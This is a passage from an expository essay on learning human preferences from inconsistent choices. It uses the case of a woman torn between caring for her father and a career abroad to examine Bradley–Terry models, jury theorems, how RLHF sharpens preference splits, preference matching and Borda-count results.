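where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a person with limited discernment, whose errors about each option have a standard deviation of σ, the probability is Φ(Δ/(√2 σ)). Both formulas divide an average gap by an amount of noise, so a learner that expects errors will find them in either person.

Suppose Ana's weight clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average gap between staying and going would be 1 point and the noise would be 2, so she would say "stay" 69% of the time. Someone who always valued staying 1 point more but made errors of the right size would say it equally often. Comparing the original post with the improved one again helps to tell these two people apart, because Ana's noise then falls from 2 to 0.02. Noise that grows whenever values pull in opposite directions suggests ambivalence but doesn't prove it,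 because a person with one utility function may also make larger errors when two options are very different.

How a system acts depends on which interpretation its designer builds in. If 40% of Ana's answers are mistakes, a system that is confident of her true utility helps her by overruling them. If her preferences really shift, the answers it overrules are as sound as the ones it follows. Deciding between the two interpretations requires evidence from other behaviour, such as whether she would pay to postpone the decision or say that she cannot rank the options.

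### A score gap is not a strength of preference

Bradley–Terry measures the gap between two options in units of noise. With the noise level written out as s, the formula becomes

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_stay − v_go)/s))

A utility gap of 0.41 with a noise level of 1 produces a 60% share, and so does a gap of 4.1 with a noise level of 10. Standard practice sets the noise level, s, to 1, which hides this ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. If Ana picks tea over coffee on 60% of mornings, then with s set to 1 the gap between them is 0.41, the same as the gap between her father and her career.

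The noise level can also change while the preference stays the same. Suppose Ana had a settled preference with a gap of 0.41, and exhaustion doubled her noise. Her share of "stay" answers would fall from 60% to 55%, and a system that refitted its scores would estimate a smaller gap, even though she cared about staying as much as before. Comparisons between people are just as unreliable. If a friend in the same position says "stay" 90% of the time, his gap is 2.2, but he may just be more consistent than Ana, not more devoted to his father.

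When a person's values conflict, the scores exaggerate differences that involve no trade-off and shrink the ones that matter most to her. Averaged over Ana's range of weights, staying is worth 1 point more than going, and the improved post is worth 0.09 points more than the original one. But she picks the improved post every time and picks staying only 60% of the time. If a system fits Bradley–Terry to each pair separately, the score gap is 0.41 for the larger difference and grows without limit for the smaller one.

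A partial remedy is to measure how much one option must change before the person splits evenly between the two. Ana splits her answers evenly once the post's vocation score rises from 10 to about 12.2, so her average lean towards staying is equivalent to an increase of roughly one-fifth in that score. This figure does not depend on the unit of noise, but it describes only the middle of her range. A person with a settled weight of 0.55 would split evenly at the same score.

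### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's ratio rule implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A well-known counterexample, which Turansick traces to Gérard Debreu in 1960, involves a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Since the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even and the two buses are equally attractive, Luce's rule predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time. But a commuter who does not care about paint will still drive half the time and divide the other half between the buses.

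The same thing would happen if a second employer offered Ana an identical post abroad. The strengths would be 1.5 for staying and 1 for each post, so Luce's rule predicts that she would stay 1.5/3.5 of the time, or 43%. The rule now predicts that she would go more often than not, although nothing about her father, her career or her values has changed. In fact, Ana would still say "stay" 60% of the time and split the remaining 40% between the two employers.

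Luce's rule works well when every option is duplicated equally. Yellott imagines a person who chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then faces the same number of identical cups of each. Her chance of ending up with coffee should stay the same, and under Luce's rule it does. Yellott proved that among models with independent noise, only the Gumbel version always has this property. The rule runs into problems when only one option has duplicates.

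Pairwise data can reveal the problem too, because the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores have to add up. Ana says "stay" 60% of the time against the original post, a gap of 0.41, and 59% of the time against the improved post, a gap of 0.36. The improved post should therefore score about 0.04 above the original, and she should choose it 51% of the time, but she chooses it 100% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three shares. Two chatbot answers that differ by one corrected mistake have the same structure, since everyone prefers the corrected one but people may disagree, or waver, about how either compares with an answer in a different style.

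This happens because the model assumes that each option has its own independent noise. Whatever makes the red bus appealing on a given morning also makes the blue bus appealing, and when Ana thinks mainly about her career, she values both posts more. Thurstone's full equation allows for this through the correlation r, and he gave the example of a judge in a generous mood who overrates both samples of handwriting. Researchers often drop the correlation for convenience. Luce's model and its variants are the most commonly used random utility models partly because their parameters are easy to recover from data, as Turansick notes, but they make predictions like the one about the buses. McFadden himself warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that people can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice behind it.

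A model that allows for correlation could fit Ana's choices, but it would not explain why she wavers, because errors shared by both posts would also fit them.

### Different rankings behind the same frequencies

A designer could try to avoid these problems by dropping the formula and estimating the probabilities of Ana's rankings directly, as Block and Marschak's model allows. The choice frequencies determine those probabilities when there are three options or fewer, but Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that they may not when there are four.

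Suppose that Ana has two lesser options. She could keep her present job and visit her father at weekends, or she could take a short remote contract in the field she trained for. Every day, she prefers either main option to either lesser one. To match Fishburn's numbers, suppose also that on exactly half of all days she leans towards staying. Here are two different accounts of how she ranks the four options.

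| Account | Half of all days | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | stay, post, visits, contract | post, stay, contract, visits |
| Crossed | stay, post, contract, visits | post, stay, visits, contract |

The two accounts have no ranking in common, but they predict the same frequencies for every menu. If staying and the post are both available, she picks each half the time. If only one of them is available, she always picks it. If only the visits and the contract are left, she picks each half the time.

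The matched and crossed accounts describe different people. In the matched account, Ana's concern for her father explains both choices, so on days when she wants to stay she also prefers the visits. In the crossed account, she prefers the contract on those days, perhaps because she thinks weekend visits would only upset him. If Ana says "stay" and then both main options fall through, the system should arrange visits if the matched account is right and accept the contract if the crossed account is right. Choice frequencies reveal how often she prefers staying to the post and how often she prefers the visits to the contract but, as Turansick explains, not how often she has both preferences at once.

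The problem in the example arises whenever there are four or more options and every possible ranking has some chance of occurring. Another set of probabilities then fits the frequencies equally well. Turansick also shows that finding out which rankings occur at all is as hard as finding their exact probabilities. A system that sees only pairs can learn even less. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise comparisons from annotators of several hidden types cannot reveal the mix of types, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. One annotator whose ranking changes from day to day poses the same mathematical problem as several annotators who each have a fixed ranking.

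Richer data can help distinguish the matched and crossed accounts. If the system asks Ana both questions on the same day, before her weight has time to change, the two accounts make opposite predictions. According to Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, Dutta and colleagues have shown that similar linked choices can determine the probabilities.

Assumptions about the form of the preferences can also help. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if the options are lotteries and each of a person's shifting preferences obeys expected utility theory, her choice frequencies uniquely determine the distribution of those preferences. Lin extends the result to people who give extra weight to disappointment. But the result is fragile. Under another modest extension of expected utility theory, the distribution is guaranteed to be unique with three possible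 prizes but not with four.

Ana's case shows how structure helps. Suppose only her weight on care varies and the scores are known. She prefers staying to a post with vocation score k when her weight exceeds k/(10 + k). At a score of 10, the threshold is 0.5 and she says "stay" 60% of the time. At 15, the threshold is 0.6 and she says it 40% of the time, and at 23.3, the threshold is 0.7 and she says it 20% of the time. By varying the offer, a system could map the full range of her weights, from 0.3 to 0.8. This would show exactly how her stated preferences vary, but not whether one weight in that range is the true one.

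### When a new option makes an old one more popular

In every random utility model, adding an option to a menu never raises the share of choices going to an option that was already there. This property is called regularity. It holds because a ranking that puts staying first on a long menu also puts it first on any shorter menu made by removing other options, so staying is chosen at least as often from the shorter menu. This is true whether the rankings are real preferences or the products of error, so a test of regularity cannot tell those two readings apart, though a violation would rule out both.

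Some people vary their answers on purpose, as the experiments with repeated questions found. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) model a person with complete, stable preferences over lotteries. She considers every way of randomising between the options on a menu and chooses the mixture that gives her the best lottery. If she prefers some mixture of two options to either option alone, she will choose randomly even though her preferences never change. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that she must violate regularity on some menu, unless she randomises only when indifferent.

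The reason is that a mix of two options can be much more valuable than either option alone. Imagine a different Ana who wants a balance between care and vocation. She judges a plan by its expected care score raised to the power 0.6, multiplied by its expected vocation score raised to the power 0.4. This rule is a variant of an example in *Deliberately Stochastic*. If she stays with probability p, her expected scores are 10p and 10(1 − p), and the best value of p is 0.6. She too says "stay" 60% of the time, but she does so to hedge between care and vocation.

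Suppose she also has a compromise option, such as a part-time post with long visits home, that scores 5.9 on care and 3.9 on vocation. She ignores it because her 60/40 mixture has expected scores of 6 and 4. If the post abroad then disappears, she can no longer create that mixture. Her best plan is to take the compromise 98% of the time, because staying scores nothing on vocation and the compromise is almost as good as the mixture she lost.

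| Menu | "Stay" when her weight shifts | "Stay" when she hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, post | 60% | 60% |
| Stay, post, compromise | 60% | 60% |
| Stay, compromise | 62.5% | 2% |

For the hedger, adding the post to the last menu raises the share of "stay" from 2% to 60%, which no random utility model allows. For the Ana whose weight shifts, adding the post lowers that share from 62.5% to 60%. A system with data from only the first two menus could not tell these people apart.

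A violation of regularity does not prove that someone is hedging. In many experiments, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes the better one more popular. A person who randomises as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe would not respond this way, because a clearly worse option can never improve her best mixture. Regular behaviour does not rule out deliberate randomising either. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, people benefit directly from spreading their choices, and those choices satisfy regularity.

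Still, it would be useful to ask Ana about the compromise. If her share of "stay" answers fell sharply once the post was unavailable, the system should stop looking for a hidden score or a shifting weight, because the balance between her two values would be what she wanted. If the share held at around 60%, this kind of hedging would be unlikely, and the system would still need to find out whether she was making mistakes or was torn.

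## The most frequent answer as the target

If Ana's changes of answer are mistakes, a system should learn her most frequent answer, which is "stay". Some choice theorists define preference this way. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking options from forced choices, explains that Block and Marschak counted a person as preferring one option to another if she picks it at least half the time.

### Why a majority of answers can be reliable

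In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is likely to be right. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that each juror independently has the same probability p, above one half, of giving it. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. Ana's answers on different occasions can take the place of the jurors' votes.

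We can see why more answers help by adding two to an odd number of them. The new pair can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one answer. In that case, all but one of the existing answers cancel out, and the remaining one, which is right with probability p, decides the majority. The new pair then corrects a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturns a right one with probability p(1 − p)². When p is 0.6, these probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6%, so the pair helps more often than it harms. At the same p, the majority is right 65% of the time with three answers, 75% with 11, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

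*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that, under these conditions, following the majority has the lowest error rate of any rule, provided that both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand.

The most frequent answer works best as a target for the person with limited discernment, who has a settled preference for staying but states it only 60% of the time. A system that collected 101 answers and followed the majority would almost certainly do what the person wants.

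### What fails when a person is torn

Jury theorems assume that there is a correct answer for the majority to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption, and note that some critics reject it for questions about values or preferences. They also describe a version in which each voter has a true preference of her own and can be mistaken about it. That version would fit Ana if she had a settled preference, but if she is genuinely ambivalent, she has none, and her answers are not attempts to report one.

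By the law of large numbers, Ana's share of "stay" answers settles at 60% whatever is causing her to waver. Asking her often enough will therefore establish that "stay" is her most frequent answer, but further answers cannot show whether she has a preference behind them.

The error reading also requires a high error rate. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, models a person who has fixed preferences during a block of questions and errs on each answer with a probability e below one half. Such a person gives different answers to a repeated question with probability 2e(1 − e). To explain Ana's split with a single fixed preference, e would have to be 0.4, and she would contradict herself on a repeated question 48% of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, find the error reading reasonable for highly consistent people,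 but call a theory that allows error rates near 50% "unsatisfying".

Independence can fail too. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that anything influencing several votes at once, even the temperature of the jury room, makes them dependent. Ana's weight on care influences all the answers she gives on one day, so 101 answers from one evening would be no more informative than a single answer. Spreading the questions over many days would fix this.

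More answers can even make the majority more likely to be wrong. If Ana's true weight were 0.45, which her choices cannot rule out, most of her answers would be wrong, and the majority of 101 answers would be wrong 98% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply to such worries that a voter who learned she was usually wrong could reverse her judgments. But Ana cannot learn this, because only her own answers indicate which option is correct.

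### How reward training turns a split into near-certainty

A designer can make the most frequent answer the target without meaning to. When developers train a chatbot to earn a high average score from the reward model, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

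Suppose the system advises Ana, and the starting model recommends staying and going equally often. Her Bradley–Terry scores are 0.41 for staying and 0 for going. If the trained system recommends staying with probability q, training maximises

0.41q − β[q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0.41/β

The log-odds of recommending "stay" therefore equal the score gap divided by β. When β is 1, the system reproduces Ana's 60%. When β is 0.1, the log-odds are ten times as large and the system recommends staying 98% of the time. With no penalty, only 0.41q remains, which is largest when q is 1, so the system always recommends staying.

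| Share of answers for each option | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% | 100% |

Developers typically set β, the weight on the KL penalty, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that developers use this penalty to stop the chatbot from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The penalty affects how the system treats a divided preference only as a side effect.

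Both papers are about disagreement between people, but the formula is the same when one person's answers conflict. Both also propose training methods that preserve the split between answers.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because a single number controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximising the average score, and that the penalty only opposes it. Ana's case supports the second view, since removing the penalty raises the figure from 98% to 100%. Better training algorithms would not help. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the penalty is weak, the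 objective itself tends to favour concentrating on one kind of answer.

This sharpening is useful if the variation is error. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. They note that sharpening works much like a majority vote in such data. Its usefulness therefore depends, like the jury argument, on there being a settled preference underneath the noise.

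Training does not always produce the most frequent answer. If the starting model recommended staying 10% of the time, the trained system would recommend it 14% of the time with β at 1, and 87% with β at 0.1. If the starting model recommended staying only 0.1% of the time, the trained system would recommend it about 6% of the time even with β at 0.1. Lopsided starting points are common. When Xiao and colleagues had the language model Llama-2-7B generate pairs of answers, it usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, possibly because the answers differed in length. In such cases the system's advice may match neither Ana's split nor her most frequent answer.

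### When majorities go round in a circle

With three or more options, pairwise majorities may not produce a ranking. Suppose Ana also cares about money and has a third option, a well-paid job in the capital. This job is closer to her father than the post abroad, but it is outside her field. Staying pays the least but lets her keep some work in her field. Care, money and vocation each dominate her thinking on a third of days.

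| What dominates that day | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | stay | capital | post |
| Money | capital | post | stay |
| Vocation | post | stay | capital |

Ana prefers staying to the capital on care days and vocation days, the capital to the post on care days and money days, and the post to staying on money days and vocation days. Each preference holds two thirds of the time, so her majority preferences form a cycle, although her ranking on any single day is consistent. If she is offered all three options at once, she picks each a third of the time, so she has no single most frequent answer there either.

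Condorcet discovered this paradox in elections. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example of how it can arise within one person. An academic meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so her choices over the term form the same kind of cycle.

If a system settled Ana's choice through a series of pairwise questions, the result would depend on the order of the questions. If it first compared staying with the capital, staying would win and then lose to the post. If it first compared the capital with the post, the capital would win and then lose to staying. Each option wins under one of the three possible orders.

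A reward model would not reveal the problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no set of scores can fit a two-thirds cycle. Each two-thirds majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. If the system sees each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score, as it would for someone who did not care which option she got.

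If Ana weighs only care and vocation, her majority answers cannot form a cycle. Each comparison flips at a single weight, so the majority on every pair agrees with her ranking at the middle of her range, 0.55. A cycle requires at least three considerations, which is not unusual in a decision about where to live and work.

Psychologists disagree about how often individuals show such cycles. In 1969 Amos Tversky had eight students choose between pairs of gambles 20 times each and reported cyclical majorities. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a later reanalysis in which only one of these violations was statistically significant. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found the evidence for cyclical majorities weak. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, examined six replications of Tversky's task and concluded that many participants'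 majority choices predictably violate transitivity. These experiments used gambles, which involve fewer considerations than Ana's decision, so cycles may be rare in the laboratory and still matter in personal decisions.

An absence of cycles would not show that a person has a settled preference. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) prove that some random ways of choosing produce consistent rankings most of the time. A cycle in the tallies is also ambiguous. Birnbaum describes two hypothetical people, one who ranks three options consistently in every block of questions and another who contradicts herself in every block, whose overall percentages are almost identical. To tell which of them Ana resembles, a system would have to record her answers to all three questions on the same day.

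### Changing the occasions or the wording

Even with two options, the most frequent answer depends on when the system asks. Suppose the system runs on Ana's work computer and so reaches her twice as often on days when she is thinking about her career. It would record "go" 57% of the time and conclude that she wants to leave. "Go" becomes the most frequent answer whenever the system reaches her on "go" days more than one and a half times as often as on "stay" days. To correct for this, the designer would have to decide which mix of occasions represents the real Ana, and the designer cannot work that out from her answers.

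Wording has a similar effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to remain in the European Union differs from asking whether membership is "better" or whether the country "should" remain. Their point is conceptual, but it applies to Ana. "What do you want to do?" might draw her attention to the career, and "What should you do?" to her father. If the first wording lowered her weight on care by 0.06 on every occasion, her range would run from 0.24 to 0.74, and she would say "stay" only 48% of the time. Perhaps wanting to do something and judging that one should do it are different, in which case neither wording is biased, but the designer would still have to choose which question defines the target.

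Someone who said "stay" 99% of the time would be largely unaffected by such changes, but their modal answer is the same as that of someone who said it 51% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object to defining preference by majority for the same reason, since it treats a choice probability of 0.500001 exactly like a probability of one. The target is also easier to learn for the first person. At 99%, one answer is nearly always enough. For the majority of sampled answers to be right 95% of the time, a system needs about 65 independent answers at 60% and nearly 6,800 at 51%. At one question a day, collecting 6,800 answers would take more than 18 years, and few people's values stay fixed for that long.

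### The most frequent answer as a default

A defender of the most frequent answer can reply that the system has to do something. Ana's offer lapses on Friday, and if nobody can reach her, "stay" is the answer she would most likely have given. A system that knows only how often she gives each answer can expect to match her at most 60% of the time, which it does by always choosing "stay".

This is a reasonable argument for a default when little is at stake, but anyone who makes it concedes that the most frequent answer is not what Ana values. The system chooses "stay" because it has to choose something, so it has no grounds for treating her "go" answers as mistakes. Other defaults, such as whichever option is easier to reverse, then need to be considered too.

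Counting answers also ignores how much is at stake each time. Imagine someone with Ana's options whose weight on care is 0.52 on 60% of days and 0.2 on the rest. On most days staying is worth 0.4 points more than going, and on the others going is worth 6 points more. Her most frequent answer is "stay", although going is worth over 2 points more on average. A defender could object that points on different days are not comparable, but then we also have no basis for counting each day's answer equally.

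The default also doesn't cover cases where the system can ask Ana. If it asks her on a Friday and she says "go", as she does two Fridays out of five, a designer who regards her most frequent answer as her true preference has to treat her reply as an error. A designer who regards the most frequent answer only as a fallback can accept what she says.

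## Choice probabilities as the target

A designer who wants to keep Ana's "go" answers can use the whole 60/40 split in two ways. A matching system would choose staying on 60% of occasions and going on 40%. An averaging system would estimate how much each option is worth to her on each occasion and always choose the option with the higher average, even if she picks it less often.

### Training a system to match the split

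Standard reward training with a weak penalty turns a 60/40 preference into something close to 100/0. Xiao and colleagues designed an alternative called preference matching, for which the best possible solution is the split itself. If π(y) is the probability that the system gives answer y, and r(y) is that answer's score, training maximises the average of

r(y) − ln π(y)

The second term is large for answers the system rarely gives. Its average is the entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads its answers. With scores of 0.41 for staying and 0 for going, a system that recommends staying with probability q maximises

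0.41q − q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0.41, so q is 0.6. The Bradley–Terry model converts Ana's log-odds into a score gap, and the entropy term converts the gap back into the same log-odds.

The proof works for any number of answers. Let p(y) = e^(r(y))/Z be the probabilities that the scores imply, where Z is the sum of e^(r(y)) over all answers. Then r(y) = ln p(y) + ln Z, and the objective becomes ln Z minus the KL divergence of the system's probabilities from p. Training cannot change ln Z, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the system's probabilities equal p. Unlike the standard penalty, the entropy term does not depend on the starting model. If that model recommends staying only 10% of the time, preference matching still raises the figure to 60%, while standard training with β at 1 raises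 it only to 14%.

The method failed when Xiao and colleagues first applied it to text. A language model can produce an enormous number of strings, nearly all meaningless, and the entropy term rewards it for producing them. Perplexity, which is usually low for natural text, was about 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard training. The researchers then restricted the entropy term to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept a penalty for departing from the starting model on the rest.

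This version produced readable text and matched the reward model more closely. The researchers measured the divergence between the system's and the reward model's probabilities on pairs of answers, where zero is a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, but the answers more than doubled in length. For comparison, a system that always told Ana to go would have a divergence of 0.92 from her 60/40 split. The trained models were still far from matching the reward model, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model matched people.

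Even perfect training might not reproduce Ana's split, because the formula counts each wording as a separate option. Suppose there are five ways to phrase the advice to stay, each with a strength of 1.5, and ten ways to phrase the advice to go, each with a strength of 1. The system would recommend staying 7.5/17.5 of the time, or 43%. This is the red bus and blue bus problem again, and it is hard to avoid in language because almost any advice can be paraphrased.

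### Later work on matching

Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one that controls variety and one that keeps the system close to the starting model. With the first at full strength and the second at a tenth of that, a starting model that recommends staying 10% of the time ends up recommending it 55% of the time. But in their experiments, the best results came from a setting between standard training and full matching. Quality dropped as variety increased, possibly because the system was also copying noise in the raters' choices.

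*Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives a similar objective differently, by treating alignment as transferring a distribution of preferences into a language model. The result is the standard objective plus an entropy term, which the paper describes as a correction. The paper also proves that the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

Experiments have been less encouraging. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models of three sizes to summarise text, with an objective that included an entropy bonus but not the starting model. At a learning rate where standard training worked well, every model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, whatever the size of the bonus. A lower learning rate helped the smallest model, but that model did equally well without the bonus. The middle-sized model never improved on its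 starting point. These were single runs on one task, and they did not restrict the bonus to likely answers, which Xiao and colleagues found necessary.

Another approach, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, so that the system chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. To reproduce Ana's split, the designer would have to supply her strengths of 1.5 and 1 as rewards. If the designer supplied her Bradley–Terry scores of 0.41 and 0 instead, the system would always recommend staying.

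Nash learning from human feedback trains a system to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival system, without assigning scores to the answers. With Ana's 60/40 split, the winning strategy is to recommend staying every time. The method mixes its answers only when no option beats all the others, as in a majority cycle. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth formula for turning choice shares into payoffs can guarantee that the system matches a chosen split, even if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

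### Matching a choice made once

Suppose Ana's offer lapses on Friday and nobody can reach her. A matching system would choose "stay" with 60% probability. Its choice would agree with the answer she would have given that day 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas always choosing "stay" would agree 60% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is a mistake when the goal is to guess correctly.

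The lottery does no better if the aim is to maximise Ana's average utility. Averaged over her range of weights, staying is worth 5.5 points and going is worth 4.5, so a 60/40 lottery is worth 5.1. No lottery between two options can have a higher average utility than the better option. And if Ana had a settled preference for staying but gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, a system that matched her choice probabilities would wrongly choose going 40% of the time.

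Matching suits the Ana who hedges because she prefers the 60/40 lottery to either option, and her answers are evidence of that preference. This reason does not apply to an Ana whose weighting shifts from day to day, because she prefers one definite option on each occasion and has never asked for a lottery. There may be other reasons to choose at random when no fact settles which option ranks higher, as the philosopher Robert Williams has argued, but they do not depend on how often she gives each answer.

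A system can also use the split without choosing at random in proportion to it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers divide 90/10 or 20/80. The chain needs an accurate estimate of those shares, and it can get one without choosing its menu at random. Similarly, a system could tell Ana that she has leaned towards staying six times out of ten and leave the decision to her.

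### Matching a choice that recurs

Matching makes more sense when the same choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose Ana has stayed, and each weekend she either visits her father or works on a project in her field. If she visits on 60% of weekends, she spends time on both things she values, which she wouldn't if she made the same choice every weekend.

A lottery is still a clumsy way to achieve this. If the system chose independently each weekend, she would have about a one in 18 chance of making three or fewer visits in ten weekends. A schedule with six visits in every ten weekends would give her the same balance without that risk. If the weight she gives each option shifts and she can say each Friday what she wants, following her answer would be better still. A system that matches how often she chooses each option but ignores her mood would often send her to visit on the weekends when she most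 wanted to work.

Matching works best for small choices where variety has some value of its own. Slocum and colleagues mention a writer with no strong preference between two synonyms, for whom a model with standard training would pick the same word nearly every time. They also describe a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% another. If only the less popular technique works, a system that always tries the more popular one will never solve the problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that sampling from several learned reward models over repeated use can be particularly valuable in creative work. A poor draw does little harm in all these cases because the person can reject it and try again, which Ana cannot easily do with a job abroad.

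### Averaging over moods

Counting answers ignores how much is at stake each time, and averaging corrects for this. A second version of Ana has two moods. On 60% of occasions her weight on care is 0.55, so staying is worth 5.5 points and going is worth 4.5. On the other 40% her weight is 0.3, so staying is worth 3 points and going is worth 7.

She answers "stay" most often. But staying is better by only 1 point in the first mood, and going is better by 4 points in the second. The average advantage of staying is therefore 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4, or −1 point, so a system that averages over her moods would choose going.

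*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. A chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but the minority who qualify would benefit enormously. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, even though mentioning it has higher average utility.

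The argument for averaging assumes that a point of utility in one of Ana's moods is worth the same as a point in the other. If we instead rescale her utilities in each mood so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, staying is ahead by 1 in the first mood and behind by 1 in the second. Its average advantage is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the system would choose staying.

| How utilities are scaled | Advantage of staying, first mood | Advantage of staying, second mood | Average | Choice |
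|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two weights add up to 1 | +1 | −4 | −1 | go |
| One point of care is always worth 1 | +1.8 | −13.3 | −4.2 | go |
| From 0 to 1, two options | +1 | −1 | +0.2 | stay |
| From 0 to 1, with a worthless third option | +0.18 | −0.57 | −0.12 | go |

With two options, rescaling each mood's scores to run from 0 to 1 always favours the most frequent answer, because it erases every difference in strength. The last row adds an option that scores nothing on care or vocation. Ana would never choose it, but it becomes the zero point in both moods and changes the result back to going. The target is therefore unstable, since adding an irrelevant option can change it.

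### Why choices do not fix the scale

On any one occasion, Ana picks the option with the higher utility. Multiplying all her utilities on that occasion by ten wouldn't change her choice. Offering her lotteries would reveal more, such as whether the gap between staying and going is larger than the gap between going and some third option. But it would only let us compare gaps within the same mood, because multiplying all her utilities in that mood by ten wouldn't change her choices between lotteries either.

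The scale therefore has to come from somewhere else. Let k be the worth of a point in the second mood relative to a point in the first. The average advantage of staying is then 0.6 − 1.6k, so the system should choose staying if k is below 0.375 and going if it is above. Ana's choices are all compatible with k being on either side of that threshold.

Economists have the same problem when they add up different people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce the same choice shares but differ in average utility, even with only two options. Error rates can supply the missing scale only with an assumption about how noisy each person is. For Ana, that would mean assuming she is equally noisy in both moods.

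Comparing Ana's two moods may be easier than comparing two people, since she can remember both. She might say that her "go" days feel far more urgent. This is useful evidence, but her choices alone don't provide it, and she has to make the comparison in one mood or the other. If she thinks about it on a "go" day, her father's needs may already seem less pressing than they did in the other mood.

Other measures have similar gaps. A system could ask Ana how much money she would give up to get her way in each mood, but the amounts are comparable only if money matters equally to her in both. Halpern and colleagues note that the time people take to answer can carry information about how strong their preferences are. To compare Ana's moods this way, the system would have to assume that she answers equally fast in both when her preferences are equally strong.

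Even with an agreed scale, we would still have to decide whether to average at all. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities together favours the first. If we replace the people with Ana's moods, the first option is one she could live with on any day, and the second is one she would be glad of half the time and regret the other half. She might reasonably prefer the steadier option, a preference that averaging doesn't capture.

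### What a single score averages

Designers rarely choose a scale deliberately. They fit one score per option to all the comparisons, and the fitting method determines the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which scale results. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the learning system's input. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions and the day of the week. Ana's mood also fits the definition.

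Bradley–Terry scores provably rank options by their Borda count when comparisons come from varying hidden contexts and cover all pairs equally. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

The proof has three steps.

1. Training adjusts each score until the errors in the model's predictions cancel out. At that point, the average win rate the model predicts for each option equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count.
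2. The model's predicted win rate for an option rises with that option's score.
3. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in the first step to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments. Early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. The version for hidden context drops this assumption, so it applies to someone like Ana, whose answers no set of scores can reproduce.

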